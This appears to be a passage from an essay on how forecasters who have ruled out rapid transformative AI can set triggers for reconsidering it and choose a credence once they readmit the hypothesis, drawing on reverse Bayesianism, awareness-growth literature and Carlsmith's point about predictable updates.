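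Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), argues that even people close to a breakthrough can miss it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for 50 years, and two years later the brothers flew. Yudkowsky adds that people may see a sign and still wait for others to react. In a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, 75% of students reported smoke entering the room when they were alone, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, and Yudkowsky thinks that nothing will do the same for AGI. Agreeing on a trigger in advance gives people a kind of alarm that makes reacting less embarrassing, but it doesn't help if the technology gives no sign.

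Excluding a hypothesis can also stop people from noticing evidence for it. In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (2018), Tristan Gagnon-Bartsch, Matthew Rabin and Joshua Schwartzstein model people who attend only to information that their current beliefs make relevant. A mistaken belief can then last indefinitely, even if attention takes almost no effort, because the person sees no reason to look at the facts that would correct it. For example, someone who is certain that a branded painkiller works better than the generic version will never compare the two.

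A sceptic who has excluded transformative AI is in a similar position. They have no reason to read about progress in AI, or to remember what they happen to read. Making the information easier to find won't solve this. They need to arrange in advance to check for the trigger, or ask somebody who follows the subject to tell them when it has occurred.

Even people who notice a sign can decide that it doesn't count. Etzioni credited AlphaGo's victory over human champions at Go to the engineers who built it, and someone could say the same about any machine's achievement. Believers can move a threshold too, by treating every new product as the sign they were waiting for. People can also have honest reasons to discount a result. One reader of the critic's response thought that developers could train a machine to pass the Winograd schemas without giving it much understanding, and preferred an open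 conversation with an expert examiner. Forecasters should settle such doubts when they choose the test.

### False alarms and delay

Jaynes stressed that probability theory alone can't determine how much evidence should be enough to settle a decision, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. For the student choosing a long training program, reconsidering transformative AI is worth 40 hours if its probability is above 1 in 250, so the student could accept almost 250 false alarms for every true one. Later false alarms would also take less time than the first, since the student would already have done most of the reading.

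A trigger should therefore raise the probability of the hypothesis above 0.4%, or odds of 1 to 249. Someone who excludes transformative AI to save time has usually judged that its probability is below some ceiling, even if they have no exact figure. The lower the ceiling, the more strongly the trigger must favour the hypothesis.

| Highest credence the student would allow beforehand | How many times likelier the trigger must be if the hypothesis is true |
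|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 400 |
| 1 in 1 million | 4,000 |

Watching for many signs makes false alarms more common. If the student watches for 20 independent signs, each with a 5% chance of appearing even if transformative AI isn't coming, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The student can require several signs to appear together, but that usually means waiting longer.

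How long a person can wait depends on what they would do with the warning. Someone who would only move their savings needs a few weeks. The student may need five years to train for something else, so a sign that appears two years ahead would be almost useless to them, however reliable it was. An earlier sign would help them more, even if it often turned out to be wrong.

A usable trigger therefore has to settle several things before the evidence comes in:

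1. what would count, in terms that a sceptic and a believer would judge alike;
2. why it is much more likely if the hypothesis is true, and how long before the event it should appear;
3. who will check, and when;
4. how much time the person will then spend on reconsidering.

Someone who shares titotal's reasoning could write: "Each year a colleague will go through the talks at this conference. If a quarter of the speakers say that AI solved a problem they had tried and failed to solve themselves, I will spend 40 hours on transformative AI before the end of the year." Suppose this trigger has a 30% chance of being met in a given year if transformative AI is less than ten years away, and a 3% chance if it isn't. Meeting it would then favour the hypothesis by ten to one. That is enough to justify reconsidering the hypothesis for a person whose ceiling was 1 in 1,000. With Bouchard's revised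 ceiling of 1 in 5,000, the probability would rise only to about 1 in 500, so the person would need a stricter trigger. In either case, the trigger commits them only to reconsidering the hypothesis, not to giving it any particular credence.

No sign at a materials conference would reveal the obscure line of research that Byrnes expects. A person can partly make up for this by also choosing a date to look again, whatever has happened, because a date doesn't depend on guessing which route to transformative AI will work. For the student, an hour of reading was worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 1,000.

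## What credence a readmitted hypothesis should get

Suppose a forecaster has left rapid AI progress off their list, giving a credence of 0.45 to slow progress and 0.55 to moderate progress. A trigger then leads them to put rapid progress back. They need a credence for it, and because credences have to add up to 1, they also need to lower at least one of the other two.

In 2013 Karni and Vierø proposed a rule for adjusting the old credences, which they called reverse Bayesianism. It holds the ratios between old credences fixed when new possibilities enter. If P is a person's credence before the change and P⁺ their credence after it, then for any two incompatible possibilities A and B that both had a positive credence,

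P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Suppose the forecaster readmits rapid progress with a credence of 0.14, the average probability that economists gave it in the survey by Karger and colleagues. The forecaster then divides the remaining 0.86 between slow and moderate progress in their old proportions, giving slow progress 0.86 × 0.45, or about 0.39, and moderate progress 0.86 × 0.55, or about 0.47. This reverses conditionalisation, because if the forecaster later became certain that progress would not be rapid, conditionalising would return these credences to 0.45 and 0.55.

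Karni and Vierø derived the rule from people's preferences. Their main assumption, as *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) restates it, is that discovering a new possibility doesn't change how people rank plans whose outcomes differ only under the old possibilities. Suppose someone prefers a bond that does well if progress is slow to a share that does well if progress is moderate. Learning of a third possible future, in which both pay the same, shouldn't change that preference.

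The rule doesn't determine what credence the new possibility should get. If rapid progress gets 0.01, the other two become 0.446 and 0.545. If it gets 0.5, they become 0.225 and 0.275. Both revisions satisfy the rule, as the first one did, so the forecaster needs some other way to choose the credence for rapid progress, which is the most important of the three.

### When the old ratios should change

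There are counterexamples even to the part the rule does settle. In one from Steele and Stefánsson, your partner says she has to work late, but you then see her enter your best friend's house. You conclude the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to their simply being good friends, although you have learned nothing more about what happened that evening.

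Their scientific example is special relativity. Nineteenth-century physicists could already ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. When Einstein proposed a theory in which it doesn't, their relative confidence in the two answers changed.

A defender of the rule could say that "they are having an affair" means something different once you have thought of the party, so the old ratio no longer applies. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, and it would mean the rule constrains very little. A defender could also split the change into two steps, where the ratios stay fixed in the first and some further learning happens in the second. Steele and Stefánsson object that the second step would be hard to justify, since nothing prompts it.

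The same thing can happen with AI. To take rapid progress seriously, the forecaster has to consider that AI systems might do much of the research that improves AI. A weak version of this effect would produce moderate rather than slow progress, so merely considering the effect could give the forecaster a reason to favour moderate progress over slow.

The news that triggered the readmission can also change how probable the original hypotheses are relative to each other. Suppose AI has proved a famous conjecture, and the forecaster thinks the chance of this was 5% if progress is slow, 20% if it is moderate and 50% if it is rapid. Moderate progress was 1.2 times as probable as slow progress before the news and is 4.9 times as probable after it. Reverse Bayesianism allows this change, because it covers only the effect of new possibilities and leaves evidence to conditionalisation. But a trigger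 nearly always brings evidence, so 0.39 for slow progress and 0.47 for moderate progress can't be the forecaster's final credences.

Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021) gives two examples of a different problem. In the first, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there, and you hear singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, but then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the second, you are about to see a coin tossed and believe that coins of its kind always show a lion on the tails side, but then you learn that some show Stonehenge instead. The table's credences after each discovery are illustrative.

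| Example | Before | After | Ratio that stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 | Landlord to Bob |
| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.4, Stonehenge 0.1 | Heads to tails |

The two examples have the same structure. In each, one of two possibilities turns out to have a second version. Yet the probability assigned to the landlord should fall to allow for the other tenant, while the probability of heads should stay at one half. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule could give the right answer in both.

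Rapid progress could enter the forecaster's list in either way. Suppose they gave slow progress 0.45 because they saw a 45% chance of an electricity shortage that would hold back every kind of AI. Rapid progress is then another possibility without a shortage, like Stonehenge on the tails side, so slow progress stays at 0.45 and moderate progress falls to 0.41. If they had instead compared two detailed scenarios and found one slightly more convincing, scaling both down would make more sense, with slow progress falling to 0.39 and moderate progress to 0.47. The forecaster therefore needs to remember the reasons for the old credences as well as the numbers.

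### Repairs and rivals

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, tries to save the rule by dividing the change into two stages. People first work out how the possibilities on the old list correspond to those on the new one, then extend their credences. A version of reverse Bayesianism that takes the first stage into account can handle Mahtani's examples. Roussos's model lets people choose the correspondence themselves, though he recommends keeping any earlier reasoning that the discovery doesn't affect. A forecaster would therefore have to decide whether rapid progress is more like the other tenant or more like Stonehenge before extending their credences.

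A more traditional answer is that no special rule is needed. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024) that every new possibility splits an old one, even if the old one is just a catch-all such as "something else". Someone who has never heard of short stories and is about to unwrap a book may think it is a novel, a collection of poems or something else. When they hear of short stories, they divide their credence in "something else" between short stories and whatever remains, and keep their credences in the other two options unchanged.

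De Canson argues that people can often give a sensible credence to "something else", though critics say nobody can. If a friend who loves experimental literature gives you a book, it may be easier to judge how likely it is to be "something else" than whether it is a novel or poems. Named hypotheses can be just as obscure, since a person with no training in physics understands "supersymmetry" no better than "some other theory". This is a good reply, but it helps only a forecaster who reserved some credence for unlisted hypotheses. A forecaster who gave credences of 0.45 and 0.55 to the two listed hypotheses has none left for a readmitted one.

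Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, took six arguments for conditionalisation and asked what each implies when awareness grows. They no longer agree:

- Two arguments impose no limits. They compare plans for revising credences, and nobody can work out how well such a plan will do without knowing which new possibilities might turn up.
- Two require a person's present credences to be a weighted average of those they might end up with. This rules out very little, because a strange revision in one direction is allowed if an equally strange one in the other direction was possible.
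- Two require people to keep their old credences when a possibility splits, but impose nothing when an entirely new one appears.

Pettigrew thinks the last requirement is too strict. Suppose your friend Jan could be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and you give each a credence of one third. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. If you have no idea how common any of these views is, you might reasonably give each of the four a quarter, which raises your credence that Jan is a liberal from a third to a half. In his view, people are bound by their old credences only while they keep the outlook those credences reflect. Learning of a new possibility can make them lose part of that outlook, and they may then set new credences for that part without deferring to the old ones. Discovering a new kind of liberal might do this to your opinions about Jan's politics, but not to your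 opinion of how many white rhinos are left.

He does give a reason to change the old credences when an entirely new possibility appears. A forecaster who stays at 0.45 and 0.55 will pay $45 for a ticket worth $100 if progress is slow, and $55 for one worth $100 if it is moderate. If they buy both tickets, they break even if progress is slow or moderate and lose $100 if it is rapid, so they have no chance of a profit.

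Steele and Stefánsson's alternative applies before any new possibility arrives. It is their principle about expected changes in credence, which they call Awareness Reflection. If λᵢ is the chance that a person will end up with the credences Pᵢ, then roughly

P(A) = λ₁P₁(A) + λ₂P₂(A) + … + λₙPₙ(A).

Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that they will add a hypothesis to the list within a year and give it a credence of 0.2. Slow progress would then fall to 0.36 and moderate progress to 0.44. Otherwise they would stay at 0.45 and 0.55. The forecaster's credences now should be the averages, 0.405 and 0.495, with the remaining 0.1 set aside for hypotheses not yet on the list.

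In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson defend the principle with a Dutch book argument. A forecaster who values a ticket at $55 today and is sure to value it at $47 next year will buy it at the higher price and sell it at the lower one. But like the weighted average in Pettigrew's second pair of arguments, the principle limits only the average. Once rapid progress is on the list, the principle doesn't determine whether 0.14 is a better credence for it than 0.01.

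### How people revise their beliefs in experiments

People often keep the old ratios, as reverse Bayesianism requires. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan, Proto and colleagues, 2025) found no systematic departure from this rule when an unforeseen change left parts of the old situation in place. When a complete change of regime was possible, participants eventually abandoned their old model for a very different one. Rapid AI progress could be either kind of change, so these results don't show which response to expect from forecasters. The earlier working paper, *Reverse Bayesianism*, reports that participants did not seem to expect an unknown event when they had no reasonable way to foresee it.

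In *Testing the Maximum Entropy Approach to Awareness Growth*, Fuchs, Tešić and Hahn (2024) studied what happens when people learn of a second explanation for something they have already seen. In one story, rain was unlikely overnight, but the lawn was wet in the morning. Some participants knew from the start that a neighbour's sprinkler occasionally came on by accident. Others heard about the sprinkler only after judging how likely it was to have rained.

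The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 237 and then 288 people. Once everyone knew that the sprinkler had been on, the two groups gave similar estimates for rain. The researchers found no statistically significant difference, though they could have missed a small one. We would expect this result if people who learn of a possibility late go back and reason as though they had known of it all along.

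Some participants also estimated the chance of rain after hearing that the sprinkler existed but before hearing whether it had been on. Their estimates fell, although the drop was statistically significant only in the second experiment. This resembles the surprise-party example, where a new explanation weakens an old one before anyone confirms it.

Participants knew from the story that the sprinkler rarely came on, so they had a basis for their credence in the new possibility. A forecaster readmitting rapid AI progress has to work out a credence from nothing.

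### What a sceptic already thinks

A sceptic who has excluded rapid progress differs from someone who has never heard of it. Karni and colleagues allow for a similar case. Before scientists discovered that mosquitoes carry malaria, people could have imagined catching the disease from them but gave the idea no weight. The discovery made it a real possibility. The theory still holds fixed the ratios between the credences of possibilities that had some weight both before and after the discovery, and does not determine what credence the newly admitted possibility should get.

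Mahtani's work suggests that a sceptic might look for that credence in the attitude a forecaster already had to the hypothesis while excluding it. She argues that people can have attitudes to possibilities they aren't considering, including ones they have deliberately excluded. For example, suppose two guests discover that Bob's flat has another tenant. A first-time visitor is mildly surprised, while an old friend who has stayed many times is astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so the difference must come from attitudes they already had.

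A sceptic can ask how surprised they would have been, before the trigger, to learn that rapid progress was coming. If they would have been about as surprised as if someone had guessed a number they had picked between 1 and 1,000, they might start from 0.1%. News of the proof, with the same probabilities as before, would raise this to about 0.4%. On this view, the sceptic had a very low credence all along and wasn't paying attention to it. But Mahtani leaves open whether such attitudes are always credences. The sceptic's surprise might also reflect never having read the arguments, in which case it is a poor guide to the right credence.

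### Counting old evidence once

Sceptics keep hearing news about AI while the hypothesis is off their list, which creates what philosophers call the problem of old evidence. Suppose the forecaster hears about the proof (E) in November and readmits rapid progress (H) in December. By then they are certain of the proof, so P(E) = 1 and P(H | E) = P(H), and conditionalising on it again changes nothing. The proof will count in favour of rapid progress only if the forecaster allows for it when choosing the credence for that hypothesis.

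Forecasters can also easily count the proof twice. The table starts from credences of 0.39, 0.47 and 0.14 and uses the same probabilities for the proof as before.

| How the forecaster counts the proof | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| For slow and moderate only, with rapid then added at 14% | 15% | 71% | 14% |
| Once for all three | 11% | 51% | 38% |
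| Twice for all three | 2% | 34% | 64% |

The second row probably shows the most likely mistake for a sceptic who has been following the news. They have counted the surprise entirely as evidence for moderate progress, because they had excluded the strongest competing hypothesis.

Double counting evidence can be hard to notice. Suppose someone excluded rapid progress because they thought AI coped badly with novelty. When AI proves the conjecture, they drop that reason and raise their starting credence. If they then also conditionalise on the proof, they have counted it twice.

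The date of a borrowed estimate matters for the same reason. The economists' survey closed in February 2026, so their 14% may already reflect the Olympiad gold medal of July 2025 but cannot reflect the proofs of autumn 2026. A forecaster who borrows the figure should adjust it for the proofs but not for the medal.

### Ways to choose the number

There are four main ways to set the credence, and this table applies each to the same example. The first column of figures gives the credence in rapid progress without the proof, and the second gives it with the proof counted once.

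| Method | Without the proof | With the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Take it from a catch-all of 10% | At most 10% | At most 30% |
| Rebuild the prior with equal shares | 33% | 67% |
| Rebuild the prior from a considered judgement of 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Borrow the economists' average | 14% | 38% |
| Use a range from 1% to 14% | 1–14% | 4–38% |

The simplest source of credence for a readmitted hypothesis is the catch-all, whose size the forecaster set before knowing which hypotheses would draw on it. But sceptics who exclude a hypothesis often haven't set a catch-all aside, and one invented after the trigger for readmission is only a new estimate.

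Rebuilding the prior means estimating the credence the hypothesis would have had if it had been on the list from the start, then updating on everything learned since. Pettigrew suggests this as one way to start afresh. Its main weakness is that people can't forget what they know, so the "original" credence may already reflect some of the later evidence.

Giving every hypothesis equal credence avoids hindsight but makes each credence depend on how the forecaster divides the hypotheses. If the forecaster split slow progress into "stagnation" and "slow growth", rapid progress would start at 25% instead of 33%. The approach that Fuchs and colleagues tested, which makes credences as even as the known facts allow, has the same problem when those facts don't settle how to divide the possibilities. Equal credences are also meant for people with no relevant information, not for a sceptic who can point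 to data shortages or slow adoption.

Borrowing a forecast is quick and draws on the judgement of people who have studied the question. The borrower has to check that the forecast concerns the same event, since the economists were judging what AI would be able to do by 2030, not whether it would transform the economy. The borrower can also give the forecast partial weight. A sceptic whose own estimate is 0.1%, and who gives the economists' forecast a quarter of the weight and their own estimate the rest, would arrive at about 3.6%.

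When these methods disagree, as they do here, a forecaster is most candid in giving a range. De Canson points out that some philosophers who think a catch-all can't have a credence already recommend imprecise credences for other hard cases, and that they could do the same here. But a range as wide as 4% to 38% will leave many decisions unsettled.

For a forecaster with enough time, rebuilding the prior from a considered judgement is the best of the four methods. The forecaster has to write down a starting figure and the strength of each piece of evidence, so others can check whether anything is missing or counted twice. Someone with only an hour would do better to borrow a recent forecast and adjust it for what has happened since.

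### Updates a sceptic can foresee

Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on the risk of catastrophe from AI, noticed that many people become much more worried about AI whenever a better system comes out. In an essay soon after GPT-4's release, he argued that the added worry makes sense only if the system surprises them. People who already expect AI to improve, and know that the improvement will frighten them, should be more worried now.

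You can accept his claim and still predict which way your credence will probably move. Only the average of your possible future credences, weighted by their probability, must equal your current credence. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election can be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make them surer, because the small chance of a large fall balances the large chance of a small rise. If your credence is c and there is a chance q that it will grow to at least x times c, then c must be at least q × xc, so q can't exceed 1/x. For example, you should never think it more than 10% likely that your credence will one day be at least ten times what it is now.

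This limit is strict for people with very low credences. Thorstad once put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 1 in 5 million, and Carlsmith applies the limit to that figure. Anyone with that credence must think there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2%.

Carlsmith had made a mistake of this kind himself. His report put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% if such systems arrived. When he imagined facing them, he expected to be much more frightened than that, so he decided that 5% was too low.

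Some predictable increases in credence are harmless. In an example he credits to Katja Grace, you are on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of killing you, so the risk is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will say so. You will probably not see that sign, and your estimate of the risk will then rise to 10%. You can consistently expect this rise, but not a rise to 50%.

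Carlsmith's limit doesn't apply directly to someone who has excluded a hypothesis, because they have no credence in it to multiply. But they may well have a credence that their trigger will occur, and some idea of what credence they would give the hypothesis if it did. Multiplying the two gives the minimum credence they should have today. Suppose the student choosing a long training thinks there is a 3% chance that their trigger will occur this year, and expects to give rapid transformative AI a credence of 14% if it does. The minimum is then 0.03 × 0.14, or 0.42%. That is just above the 1 in 250 at which 40 hours of reading becomes worthwhile, so the student has no reason to wait for the trigger. If they expect to give it only 1% after the trigger, the minimum is 0.03%, and waiting is consistent with their reasons for excluding the hypothesis.

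Someone who has never thought of a possibility can't do this calculation because, as Pettigrew points out, they make a particular discovery as soon as they imagine it. Sceptics who exclude a hypothesis they understand can do it, since they can plan their response in advance. If they expect that a large response is reasonably likely, that counts against leaving the hypothesis out now.

Carlsmith accepts an exception for people who expect their later judgement to be worse, such as someone afraid of flying who knows a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane. But a sceptic who claims this exception should also plan to distrust the 14% when the time comes.
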